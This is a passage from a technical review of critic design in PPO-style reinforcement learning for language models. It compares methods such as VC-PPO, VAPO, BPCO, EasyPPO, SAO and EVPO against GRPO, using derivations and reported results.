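After pretraining, the critic still has to adapt as the policy changes. A bootstrapped training target makes this slow, because the final reward has little weight in the target for tokens far from the end. With λ = 0.95, its weight is 0.6% for a token 100 tokens before the end, and with λ = 0.99, it is about 0.004% at 1,000 tokens.

Information about the outcome eventually reaches the early tokens. Training first corrects the critic's predictions near the end of the response, which serve as targets for slightly earlier ones. With λ = 0.95, each round carries a correction back by roughly 20 tokens, so a response of 1,000 tokens needs about 50 rounds, and the policy keeps changing in the meantime.

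VC-PPO therefore uses separate values of λ for the two networks. The critic learns with λ = 1, so its target at every token is the final score, while the policy's advantages use a lower λ to reduce noise. With the critic's λ fixed at 1, AIME accuracy was 34.3% with a policy λ of 0.9, 41.3% with 0.95, 41.9% with 0.99 and 29.4% with 1. Some bootstrapping helped the policy once the critic was well initialised and had a sound target.

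With a policy λ of 0.95, the training signal for almost every token in a long response comes from changes in the critic's predictions and hardly at all from the observed score. The success of training with this setting is hard to reconcile with the finding that other critics predicted the direction of value changes barely better than chance. But those critics were smaller and came from other runs, so both findings can be right.

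Yuan and colleagues also report a run without separate λs for the policy and critic, which scored 29.4%. Its AIME and science scores match those of the run with a policy λ of 1, so it probably used λ = 1 for both. If so, it shows that the policy benefits from a λ below 1, but not that the critic needs λ = 1.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence about the critic in *VAPO*, a follow-up by an overlapping team. They trained the same base model with seven changes to PPO, then removed each change in turn. The table shows the changes that concern the critic or λ.

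| Version | AIME 2024 accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| PPO | 5% |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11% |
| VAPO without separate λs | 33% |
| VAPO without length-adaptive λ | 45% |
| Full VAPO | 60% |

Without pretraining, the run collapsed in the same way as ordinary PPO. The other four changes concern clipping, the weighting of long responses, extra imitation of correct answers, and sampling several responses per prompt. Removing any one of these lowered the score by 5 to 14 points. The full recipe peaked at 60% or 61% in each of three runs, so differences as large as those in the table are unlikely to be due to chance.

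### Adjusting λ to the length of the response

A fixed λ treats short and long responses very differently. With λ = 0.99, the final reward has a weight of 37% in the first token's advantage if the response has 100 tokens, but almost none if it has 1,000. VAPO instead sets

λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

where L is the length of the response in tokens and α is a constant. The formula follows from the GAE weights 1, λ, λ² and so on, which add up to about 1/(1 − λ). Setting this sum to αL makes the advantage look ahead over a fixed fraction of the response instead of a fixed number of tokens. The final reward's weight for the first token is then

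(1 − 1/(αL))ᴸ ≈ exp(−1/α)

which hardly depends on length. But the choice of α matters a great deal. The table compares VAPO's value with those in two later recipes, BPCO from Qi and colleagues and SAO from Hou and colleagues. The last column applies the GAE error formula to a token that leads into a stretch the critic overrates by 0.2, where the stretch fills a tenth of the response.

| Recipe | α | λ for 1,000 tokens | λ for 10,000 tokens | Weight of final reward for first token | False advantage |
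| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VAPO | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.173 |
| BPCO | 0.4 | 0.9975 | 0.99975 | 0.08 | 0.044 |
| SAO | 1.5 | 0.9993 | 0.99993 | 0.51 | 0.013 |

For early tokens, VAPO gives the final reward the same near-zero weight at every response length. Their training signal still comes from the critic's predictions alone, now over the next 5% of the response instead of the next 20 tokens. The later recipes rely much more on the observed score, so a wrong critic does less harm.

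### Building a recipe on 1,460 problems

Qi and colleagues designed a test that separates optimisation failures from a lack of ability. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 1,500 iterations on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve. A sound method should bring the training reward close to 100%, so a lower reward points to a fault in the method. They also tracked accuracy on AIME 2025, because fitting such a small set can harm performance elsewhere. They then changed PPO one step at a time, usually keeping the earlier changes.

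The first change was to the clipping rule. PPO with λ = 1 improved at first and then collapsed. PPO limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, so with a limit of 20%, a token at 0.1% can rise only to 0.12% before clipping takes effect, while a token at 90% can fall to 72%. DPPO, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, limits the absolute change in probability instead:

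|π(yₜ | sₜ) − μ(yₜ | sₜ)| ≤ ε

where μ is the policy that generated the response. With this rule and λ = 1, training was stable. The original collapse was therefore at least partly a fault in the policy update, even though it happened in a run with a critic.

Lowering λ to 0.99 made training unstable again, this time because the critic's errors could bias the advantages. Qi and colleagues kept this setting to stress-test the next changes.

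They next limited the critic's predictions to the range of the reward. A critic usually ends in a linear layer, which can output any number, and here it predicted values outside the range from 0 to 1. If it predicts 1.5 when the highest possible reward is 1, the error is at least 0.5. BPCO passes the layer's output z through a function that can't leave the range:

V = R_min + (R_max − R_min) [1/2 + arctan(z)/π]

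where π is the number 3.14…, not the policy. This change alone brought the training reward close to 1 with λ = 0.99. The bound suits only a critic that predicts the score alone, because values that include a KL penalty can lie outside the reward's range.

Replacing the critic's bootstrapped target with the observed outcome, as in VC-PPO, made the reward steadier and learning faster. The researchers then stopped normalising advantages within each batch, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies noise when the advantages are small. Normalisation also subtracts the batch's average advantage, which can turn a positive advantage negative, as happens to a token with an advantage of 0.03 when the average is 0.05. Without normalisation, the training reward was about the same and AIME accuracy was higher.

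The last change was length-adaptive λ with α = 0.4. A fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but AIME accuracy declined after an early peak. With λ = 1, accuracy did not decline in this way, but learning was slower. The adaptive version learned faster than λ = 1 and overfitted less than λ = 0.99.

### BPCO on larger tasks

Because a small test can exaggerate problems that hardly matter at scale, Qi and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,300 problems, with responses of up to 24,000 tokens. They compared BPCO with a strong critic-based baseline that had the new clipping rule, observed outcomes as targets and length-adaptive λ, and lacked only BPCO's bounded predictions and raw advantages. BPCO had higher training reward, AIME accuracy and explained variance.

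Removing the bound from a good run slowed learning and lowered AIME accuracy. Restoring normalisation did only modest harm, probably because the policy was still far from solving all its training problems, so the advantages had not yet become small.

BPCO also outperformed the critic-based baseline on two mixture-of-experts models, each with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are used for each token. For one of these models, the baseline's AIME accuracy stopped improving after 100 steps. Qi and colleagues present most of these results as curves from single runs, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

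### Showing the critic the answer

Developers discard the critic after training, so they can give it information that the policy will never have, such as the reference answer to a mathematics problem. The prompt already determines that answer, so showing it to the critic doesn't change the correct value of a prefix. It only makes the value easier to predict. For example, a critic given the answer 42 can detect that a response is heading towards 41 without solving the problem.

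Using the reference answer caused earlier overfitting on the 1,460 problems, but it sped up training and raised AIME accuracy on the larger set. Official solutions also helped a little, although only about 7,300 problems had one.

A third experiment used open-ended prompts and a judge that scored each response against a list of criteria. Showing the critic these criteria raised its explained variance but didn't improve the policy. *Le Critique* also found gains from hidden information, so the benefit to training is fairly well supported, even though better predictions don't always lead to a better policy.

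### Dropping unfinished responses

Developers set a maximum response length during training and cut off any response that reaches it. A cut-off response usually scores badly even if its reasoning was sound, so many developers leave such responses out of the policy update. This is simple in GRPO, which has no critic. With a critic, developers must also decide whether to leave these responses out of the critic's training. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows that leaving them out of the critic's training changes what the policy learns to maximise.

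Let C be the event that a response to a given prompt finishes within the limit. A critic trained only on finished responses learns E[R | C], their average score. Written out, this is

E[R | C] = Σ_{y in C} π(y) R(y) / P(C)

Differentiating the fraction gives

∇E[R | C] = E[R ∇log π | C] − E[R | C] ∇log P(C)

P(C) is the sum of the probabilities of all finished responses, so ∇log P(C) equals E[∇log π | C]. Substituting this gives

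∇E[R | C] = E[(R − E[R | C]) ∇log π | C]

The right-hand side is the policy update when the policy and critic are trained only on finished responses and the critic is accurate. Training therefore maximises the score given that the response finishes, and the update does not directly discourage responses from running out of space.

Suppose unfinished responses score 0. If a policy finishes 80% of its responses and those average 0.5, its overall average is 0.40. If another policy finishes 20% and those average 0.9, its overall average is only 0.18, yet this objective ranks it higher.

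If the critic learns from every response and only the policy update leaves out the unfinished ones, the baseline becomes E[R], and the update is

∇E[R | C] + (E[R | C] − E[R]) ∇log P(C)

The second term pushes the policy to finish whenever finished responses score better than average. Its coefficient is 0.10 for the first policy in the example and 0.72 for the second, so the push strengthens as more responses run out of space. It is still weaker than it should be, since the coefficients would be 0.50 and 0.90 in the gradient of the overall score, rescaled to match.

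This remedy also makes the critic's accuracy more important. A baseline normally has no effect on the expected update because ∇log π averages to zero over all responses. Over finished responses alone, it averages to ∇log P(C), so the baseline does affect the expected update. If the critic overrates the first policy's prompt by 0.2, the coefficient on ∇log P(C) falls from 0.10 to −0.10, and training pushes the policy away from finishing, even with λ = 1.

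The derivation treats the whole response as one action and ignores clipping, and Zhou and colleagues note that the exact result need not hold token by token. Their experimental results are still consistent with it. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 200 open-ended programming problems with graded scores and a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they excluded unfinished responses from both the policy and critic updates, the average score of finished responses rose, but nearly all responses came to exceed the limit. Without filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Filtering only the policy update worked best, but the reward still dropped near step 160. On mathematics, filtering both updates again increased truncation, and filtering only the policy update led to a later collapse.

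### Prompts with noisy scores

EasyPPO's two other changes make the critic's updates less erratic. If h is the vector of features that enters the critic's final linear layer, the average squared size of that layer's gradient at a prefix s is

‖h‖² [(V(s) − E[R | s])² + Var(R | s)]

The first term in the brackets shrinks as the critic improves, but the second doesn't, because it comes from random variation in the sampled scores. Once the critic is accurate, a prompt whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 produces gradients about ten times as large as one with a standard deviation of 0.03, so a few prompts with highly variable scores can dominate an update.

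EasyPPO divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its sampled scores, which is given a minimum value so that the weight can't become infinite. GRPO divides the policy's advantages by the same quantity, but EasyPPO's division affects only the critic, and multiplying a prompt's loss by a fixed number doesn't change the prediction that minimises it.

In practice the number isn't fixed, because the method estimates it from the same responses that train the critic. Suppose the policy solves a problem once in 16 attempts on average, and each group contains 16 responses. A group with no successes has the minimum standard deviation and gets about twice the weight of a group with one success. The critic would then settle near 0.04 instead of the correct 0.0625. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this bias is possible but found that the method worked well. The method also needs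 several responses per prompt, so it loses one of the usual advantages of a critic.

The remaining change splits each batch into four smaller ones for the critic. Training code limits the size of each gradient, so one extreme response can shrink the contribution of everything else in its batch. In smaller batches, an extreme response affects fewer others, but each gradient is noisier. The split worked only with the weighting. On the programming task without the weighting, a run with one large batch recovered from its drop in performance, while a run with four small ones collapsed permanently.

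### How much EasyPPO improves on PPO

Zhou and colleagues compared five methods on programming, mathematics and question answering with a search tool. HL-Gauss PPO's critic predicts a distribution over possible scores instead of a single number. The table shows each method's best validation score out of 100.

| Method | Programming | AIME 2024 | Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
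| PPO, filtering only the policy update | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| HL-Gauss PPO | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| VAPO | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

EasyPPO's peak scores are 1.92, 1.46 and 3.74 points higher than PPO's, which are relative gains of 14.89%, 2.28% and 9.47%. Each figure comes from one run per method and task, so the smaller differences could be chance. Peak scores also don't reflect later collapse. Every other method collapsed on at least one task, and EasyPPO collapsed on none.

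The only repeated comparison is on the programming task. None of the three EasyPPO runs collapsed, while two of the three runs that only filtered the policy update did. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because if two of the six runs had been bound to collapse under either method, there would have been a one-in-five chance that both were in the filter-only group.

The PPO, HL-Gauss PPO and EasyPPO runs used λ = 1 and made one policy update per batch. In PPO without filtering, the critic's errors could therefore add noise but hardly any bias. Those runs still collapsed, which suggests that noise alone can cause collapse. Explained variance was an unreliable warning sign. On the programming task, HL-Gauss PPO's critic came close to an explained variance of 1 only after the policy had collapsed, perhaps because a failed policy's scores are easy to predict.

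VAPO's results show that stability can depend heavily on the setting. Yue and colleagues saw no crashes in their own VAPO runs. Zhou and colleagues got poor results with VAPO, but they left out its extra imitation loss and trained a different model on different tasks.

### Warming up a large agent's critic

Critics for agents that use tools have to predict scores over much longer interactions. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a Linux terminal, with more than 300 tool calls on some tasks. The critic was the same size as the policy. They first trained both networks on about 14,600 tasks, then kept only the critic and used it to start the main run. There, they spent two batches adjusting the critic to the new reward before they began training the policy.

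In the main run, the critic's explained variance was never negative and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. In an earlier run with an untrained critic, it started at −33.6 and was negative in 30 of 58 recorded steps. At −33.6, subtracting the critic's predictions from the scores produces advantages with about 35 times the scores' variance, so a constant baseline would have been far better.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the warm-up, because the two runs also had different rewards and tasks. The earlier run gave a reward only for complete success, while the main run based the reward on how many of a task's tests passed. The final model solved 64.0% of tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 49.4% before reinforcement learning, and the warm-up may account for only part of the gain.

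In smaller runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the critic's learning rate made explained variance first turn positive at step 30 instead of step 50, but did not increase the policy's reward. Yang and colleagues concluded that the tasks were the bottleneck. If nearly every attempt at a hard task scores 0, a critic can predict the scores well without helping the policy learn.

### Keeping up in asynchronous training

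In SAO, the policy changes while responses are still being generated, which makes training harder to stabilise. Hou and colleagues updated the critic twice per policy update, pretrained it on a large dataset, and froze its attention layers, which had produced most of its unusually large gradients. They also changed GAE to skip tool output, which the policy doesn't write, so the critic's prediction at the end of one action connects directly to its prediction at the start of the next.

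The table shows what happened when they removed some of these features from a 30-billion-parameter model that solves mathematics problems with Python.

| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0% | 69.8% |
| Attention layers not frozen | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| VAPO | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Average of recent rewards instead of a critic | 79.8% | 55.3% |

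The critic's training clearly affected the final accuracy, but SAO's rule for ignoring outdated tokens prevented the collapse. VAPO collapsed after about 90 steps and ordinary GRPO after about 160, although GRPO has no critic. Both kept a form of PPO's clipping, which doesn't limit the gradient of a token that has a negative advantage and has become more likely since an older policy wrote it. If the token is now 50 times as likely, PPO multiplies its gradient by 50. SAO ignores every token whose probability has risen or fallen beyond set limits. With this rule, GRPO was stable too, and SAO trained for about 1,000 steps.

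*Li²SAO* reproduced a lighter version of SAO without the large pretraining stage. This version lagged behind early in training, which *Li²SAO* attributes to the untrained critic. The overall design was otherwise the same, so the result supports the case for pretraining.

### Pairs of small critics

Pretraining and extra updates add to the already large amount of compute that a full-size critic needs. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested whether much smaller critics would be good enough. A critic with 0.6 billion parameters could improve a policy with 8 billion, but not as much as a full-size critic could.

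Adding a second small critic and averaging the two predictions helped little at first. Both critics started from the same pretrained model and saw the same data, so they made nearly the same errors. The researchers then gave each critic half of the responses to every prompt. This made their predictions differ, and both critics still saw every problem. Splitting the data by prompt could have left each critic unfamiliar with half of the problems.

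AsyPPO beat PPO with a full-size critic by more than 6% when the policy had 4 billion parameters, and by about 3% when it had 8 or 14 billion. For the largest policy, two critics with 1.7 billion parameters each were enough. Peak memory fell by 20%, and each step took about 20 seconds less.

Some of AsyPPO's gain may come from something other than better value estimates. The method also skips the policy update on tokens where its two critics agree most closely, on the theory that the policy has little left to learn from them. In a test that reused each batch several times, skipping the 20% of tokens with the closest agreement raised accuracy by about 6 points. However, two critics from the same pretrained model can share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

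### Matching remedies to failures

Most of these remedies have not been tested with a strong KL penalty. VC-PPO and T1 used no penalty, and EasyPPO put a very weak one in the loss, so their critics never had to predict future penalties. The remedies also stabilise training towards whatever score the run provides, even if that score is wrong.

| Failure | Visible sign | Remedy | Strength of evidence |
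| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critic starts from a reward model | Predictions climb along the response, and responses shorten | Pretrain the critic on the policy's outcomes | Strong: very large effect in Yue and colleagues' test |
| Final reward fades from the critic's target | Explained variance near 1 while the reward is unstable | Use the final score as the target | Fairly strong: large effect in VAPO, same direction in BPCO |
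| Fixed λ below 1 on long responses | Held-out accuracy peaks early, then declines | Adapt λ to length | Moderate: 15 points in VAPO, but the best α is unknown |
| Critic predicts impossible scores | Values outside the reward's range | Bound the output | Moderate: small and larger tests by Qi and colleagues |
| Normalisation magnifies small advantages | Normalised advantages grow as the reward nears its maximum | Use raw advantages | Clear in a small test, modest effect at scale |
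| Critic never sees unfinished responses | More responses reach the length limit while finished ones score better | Filter only the policy update | Moderate: a derivation and runs on two tasks, but not sufficient alone |
| Noisy prompts dominate the critic's updates | Sharp swings in explained variance and gradient size | Weight prompts by the inverse of their noise | Limited: mostly one run per task by Zhou and colleagues |
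| Critic lags behind the policy | Low or negative explained variance | Warm up the critic and update it more often | Moderate for Hou and colleagues' extra updates; T1's comparison has other differences |
| Policy update moves some tokens too far | Collapse even with λ = 1 or without a critic | Change the clipping rule or ignore outdated tokens | Fairly strong: BPCO and SAO found it separately, and it also stabilised GRPO |

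## When does a critic beat sampling several answers?

A critic may not be worth using even if it trains stably. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt to get a baseline, while PPO can sample one response to each of several times as many prompts. A fair comparison therefore gives both methods the same number of responses per update. Wei and colleagues did this in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and found that the better method depends on the batch size, the amount of bootstrapping and the complexity of the task.

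### Alignment and noise scale

The policy gradient g is the direction in which a small change to the policy raises the expected proxy reward fastest. Training estimates g from a batch of B responses, and the estimate can point the wrong way because the method is biased or because the batch is too small. Wei and colleagues measure these two problems separately. The alignment c is the cosine of the angle between g and the method's average estimate, so c = 1 means the average estimate points in the same direction as g. The noise scale ν is the variance of a one-response estimate divided by the squared length of the average estimate. Both measures concern only direction, because common optimisers such as AdamW largely cancel the gradient's length.

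The expected cosine between g and the estimate from one batch is then approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B)

If the average estimate has length m, its component along g is cm. Averaging B responses leaves a variance of νm²/B, so the batch's estimate has a mean squared length of m²(1 + ν/B). Dividing cm by the square root of this gives the formula, which is accurate when the estimate's length varies little between batches.

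A larger batch reduces ν/B but can't raise the cosine above c. Bootstrapping from an imperfect critic lowers PPO's alignment, but a useful critic also lowers PPO's noise scale. GRPO has no critic, so it avoids critic errors. Subtracting the group's mean multiplies the average gradient by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size, without changing its direction, so Dr. GRPO has an alignment of 1. Ordinary GRPO's alignment can fall below 1 because it also divides by the standard deviation, which gives some prompts extra weight.

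If PPO has lower alignment but enough of an advantage in noise to lead at small batches, GRPO overtakes it at

B* = (c²_PPO ν_GRPO − c²_GRPO ν_PPO) / (c²_GRPO − c²_PPO)

For example, if PPO has c = 0.80 and ν = 200, and GRPO has c = 0.95 and ν = 1,000, the crossover is at (640 − 180.5)/(0.9025 − 0.64), or about 1,750 responses.

| Batch size | Expected cosine, PPO | Expected cosine, GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
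| 64 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| 256 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 1,024 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 1,750 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 4,096 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 16,384 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

With less bootstrapping, PPO might have c = 0.90 and ν = 300, which would move the crossover to about 5,800. If both methods had the same alignment and PPO had less noise, PPO would stay ahead at every batch size, though its lead would shrink as the batch size grew.

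Longer tasks can raise the noise scale. The simplest gradient estimate multiplies one final reward by the sum of ∇log π over all H actions. Each term in the sum averages zero given everything before it, so the average squared length of the sum equals the sum of the terms' average squared lengths. If the reward is between 0 and 1 and each term has an average squared length of at most C, the variance is at most CH. The upper bound on the noise scale then grows in proportion to H, provided that g doesn't shrink. The actual noise scale may be lower than this bound, but if both noise scales doubled, the crossover would double too.

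### Results in mathematics and terminal tasks

Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 mathematics problems and Qwen3.5-4B on terminal tasks, in which the model could use a command line for up to 64 turns. PPO's critic was pretrained and had access to hidden information such as the reference solution. PPO used length-adaptive λ, in which the constant α controls how much PPO relies on observed scores. The final score's weight in the first token's advantage is almost zero for α = 0.1, 14% for α = 0.5 and 51% for α = 1.5. The table gives average test scores.

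| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
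| Terminal | 128 | 29.1% | – | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9% | – | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9% | – | 39.1% | 38.5% |

On mathematics, the best version of PPO led by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 points at 16. At the two largest sizes, GRPO beat the PPO version that bootstrapped most and led or tied with each of the other two versions. A difference counts as a lead if it exceeds twice its standard error. On terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller sizes, and all three methods were within 0.6 points of each other at a batch size of 2,048.

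Each mathematics score is the average of three training runs, but each terminal score comes from a single run. The standard error of a terminal score covers only repeated tests of the same trained model, so it leaves out the variation between training runs. The terminal tie occurs at the largest batch size tested, so these runs can't show whether GRPO would lead with larger batches.

Every run within a setting had the same number of updates, so a mathematics run with batches of 4,096 used 1,024 times as many responses as one with batches of 4. The table therefore compares methods within each row. It doesn't show that large batches make better use of each response.

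The batch sizes at which GRPO catches up may also depend on the learning rate, which Wei and colleagues kept the same for all sizes. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter model until it reached 77% on AIME problems. When they doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 responses at the same learning rate, the run needed 67% more responses and 42% more time. When they also raised the learning rate by a factor of √2, the run needed no extra responses and took 20% less time than with the smaller batch. Scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size worked up to 8,192 responses per update but failed at 16,384.

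In separate PPO runs, Li and colleagues found that the policy's gradients shrank as the batch grew, as expected if sampling noise dominates them, but the critic's gradients hardly shrank. The best batch size may therefore differ between the policy and its critic.

Wei and colleagues didn't test the methods with rewards known to be flawed, and their language-model runs had no KL penalty. A better estimate of g, like a better critic, may help the policy exploit a wrong reward sooner, so the method that won this comparison could be the first to over-optimise. Flaws can easily enter such tasks. For example, the researchers dropped one task from their terminal tests because a missing data file let an empty report earn full marks.

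### Effects of bootstrapping and task length

Wei and colleagues used two simulated control problems to vary the length of a task without changing anything else. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright, and in HalfCheetah, it makes a two-legged robot run. Each episode lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions and gave a single reward at the end. The table shows the batch size from which GRPO did better than PPO. If the two were tied at the largest batch size, it shows the size from which PPO no longer did better.

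| Task | Actions | Against PPO, α = 0.1 | Against PPO, α = 0.5 | Against PPO, α = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 5 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
| Pendulum | 25 | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
| Pendulum | 200 | GRPO from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | GRPO from 4,096 | Tie from 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
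| HalfCheetah | 200 | Tie from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |

GRPO needed larger batches on longer tasks and on HalfCheetah, which has six controls, while Pendulum has one. Less bootstrapping also helped PPO stay ahead, as the crossover formula predicts for higher alignment.

With λ = 1, which removes bootstrapping altogether, PPO scored within 0.004 of its α = 1.5 version at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. In these tasks, a critic used only to reduce noise was therefore almost as good as one that also supplied some bootstrapping.

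A small amount of bootstrapping may matter more for language models. Venkatraman and colleagues compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.99989 on a collection of reasoning puzzles. At the lower value, the final score keeps 40% of its weight 8,192 tokens before the end. This clearly raised the reward, both for an ordinary critic and for one that was given the answers, though each curve averages only two runs. Many earlier comparisons tested λ = 1 against values such as 0.95, so they would have missed the effect of values this close to 1.

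Wei and colleagues then checked whether alignment and noise scale could account for the control results. They estimated g from about two million episodes at each checkpoint and measured the cosine between g and the gradients from smaller batches. On HalfCheetah, the formula c/√(1 + ν/B) predicted these cosines with a median error of 0.003. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200. On Pendulum, it rose from 13 to 533.

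PPO had lower alignment than GRPO at every HalfCheetah checkpoint between updates 500 and 5,000. Versions that bootstrapped more lost more alignment as training went on. PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, the formula gives PPO no advantage at any batch size.

These measurements cover one update of a fixed policy. Over a full run, PPO and GRPO produce different policies, and small differences in gradient direction may add up or cancel. The direct evidence for this explanation also comes only from the control tasks. In language-model training, AdamW and somewhat outdated responses weaken the link between the cosine and progress, so the only support there is the similar pattern of scores.

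### When the extra compute pays off

A critic saves compute only if it reduces the number of sampled responses by enough to offset the compute it uses itself. In terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and batches of 128 scored 33.8%, while GRPO needed batches of 512 to score 32.9%. Wei and colleagues estimate that PPO used 91 GPU-hours and GRPO 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. Adding all of it to this run would bring the total to about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's.

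With batches of 2,048, GRPO matched both PPO versions using 18% to 29% less compute. In mathematics, GRPO with batches of 1,024 had the highest average score of any run and used less compute than every run with larger batches. A critic was therefore worth using when there was only enough compute for small batches.

The choice between a critic and sampling several answers also depends on how much computation each response takes. Generating responses took about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours in the terminal tasks. The estimates leave out time on the processors that ran the command lines. That processor time grows with the number of responses, so including it would further favour PPO's smaller batches.

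With a fixed number of responses per batch, larger groups give GRPO a more accurate baseline but leave room for fewer prompts. Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that, if the policy solves a prompt half the time, increasing the group from 8 to 16 responses reduces the baseline's standard error from 0.19 to 0.13. It also halves the number of different prompts in the batch. However, group size probably doesn't explain the large-batch results, because Wei and colleagues found that at batches of 4,096, groups of 16 came within 0.015 of the best cosine for any group size tested.

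Qi and colleagues also compared the methods using the same total number of responses, with one response per prompt for their critic-based recipe and 16 for Dr. GRPO. The recipe did better on their larger set of mathematics problems. With two larger models, it did better on one and about as well on the other. On open-ended prompts it learned faster, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up. The comparison didn't count the critic's extra compute. They also didn't vary the batch size, and a larger batch might have closed the remaining gaps.

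### Using the critic only when it reduces noise

Developers can switch baselines during a run. *EVPO* describes a method that uses the critic as the baseline when its explained variance against the observed scores is positive, and the group's average score otherwise.

The threshold of zero follows from comparing the variance of the two advantages. Let R be the average variance of the final score from a given prefix, P_B the variance of the true values between prefixes, and P_A the variance of the critic's errors. With λ = 1, subtracting the critic's prediction leaves a variance of R + P_A, and subtracting a constant leaves R + P_B. The explained variance is therefore

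EV = (P_B − P_A)/(P_B + R)

A critic's explained variance is positive exactly when P_A is smaller than P_B. In the earlier case, half of all prefixes have a value of 0.8 and half 0.2, so P_B is 0.09 and R is 0.16. A critic whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 lowers the variance from 0.25 to 0.20, so its explained variance is 0.20. If the standard deviation is 0.4, the critic raises the variance to 0.32, and its explained variance is −0.28.

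On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, an ordinary PPO critic had an explained variance near or below zero for roughly the first 150 steps. Using the average score for the first 50 steps, or training the critic alone for 200 steps beforehand, made learning faster. In another test, the policy got worse as the researchers added more random noise to a trained critic's predictions, and it collapsed at the highest noise level.

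The table gives the best success rate on 32 test tasks, with 16 attempts at each. FrozenLake is a grid game with slippery ground, and WebShop requires finding products in an online shop.

| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.5% | 33.2% |
| PPO | 31.4% | 61.1% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| GRPO | 15.6% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 37.9% |
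| EVPO | 60.4% | 68.4% | 30.3% | 41.6% |

EVPO did best on all four tasks. On three of them, it used the critic more often as training went on, but on FrozenLake it began to use the critic less around step 80, when progress stalled. Thresholds of −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 all gave worse results than a threshold of zero.

EVPO's gain on Sokoban is large, but in mathematics it got 19 more correct answers than GRPO out of 512. The PPO runs in the table had no critic warm-up, a simpler change that might have provided part of the same benefit. EVPO keeps the critic in memory even when the critic isn't in use, so it saves no memory compared with PPO.

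The proof that EVPO never has more variance than the better baseline assumes that the explained variance is known exactly. In practice, the method estimates it from a few responses and can choose the wrong baseline. It also chooses the baseline using the same scores it then subtracts the baseline from, which can bias the gradient. A positive explained variance does not show whether bootstrapping is safe, because the derivation assumes λ = 1.

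TETHER, from Venkatraman and colleagues, blends the baselines instead of switching between them. For each response, the baseline is

(1 − ρ) × (average score of the group's other responses) + ρ × (critic's prediction)

TETHER starts training with ρ = 0. After each batch, it finds the ρ that would have predicted that batch's scores best and moves its running average of ρ towards that value. Only later batches use the new average, which avoids the bias that EVPO risks. TETHER beat an ordinary critic on all four tasks. Compared with the group average alone, it did better on reasoning puzzles and formal proofs, about the same on predicting programs' inputs and outputs, and worse on Sudoku.

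Sudoku was also the task where ρ rose highest, even though the ordinary critic did worst there. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that the critic became useful only after its early errors had held the policy back.

### GRPO in classical control

GRPO was designed for language models, where every response in a group answers the same prompt. In *Learning Without Critics?*, de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) tested it on five standard control problems, with ten runs per setting. PPO with a critic clearly beat every critic-free method on four of the problems, including HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid. The exception was CartPole, a short balancing task, where PPO often reached the maximum score and then got worse.

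GRPO did about as well as using a plain batch average as the baseline. On HalfCheetah, no method without a critic learned anything unless later rewards counted for less, and GRPO did best when each step's reward counted 10% less than the one before. de Oliveira and colleagues attribute this to HalfCheetah's fixed episode length. Episodes in the other tasks can end early, which separates good attempts from bad ones even when every action in an episode gets the same advantage.

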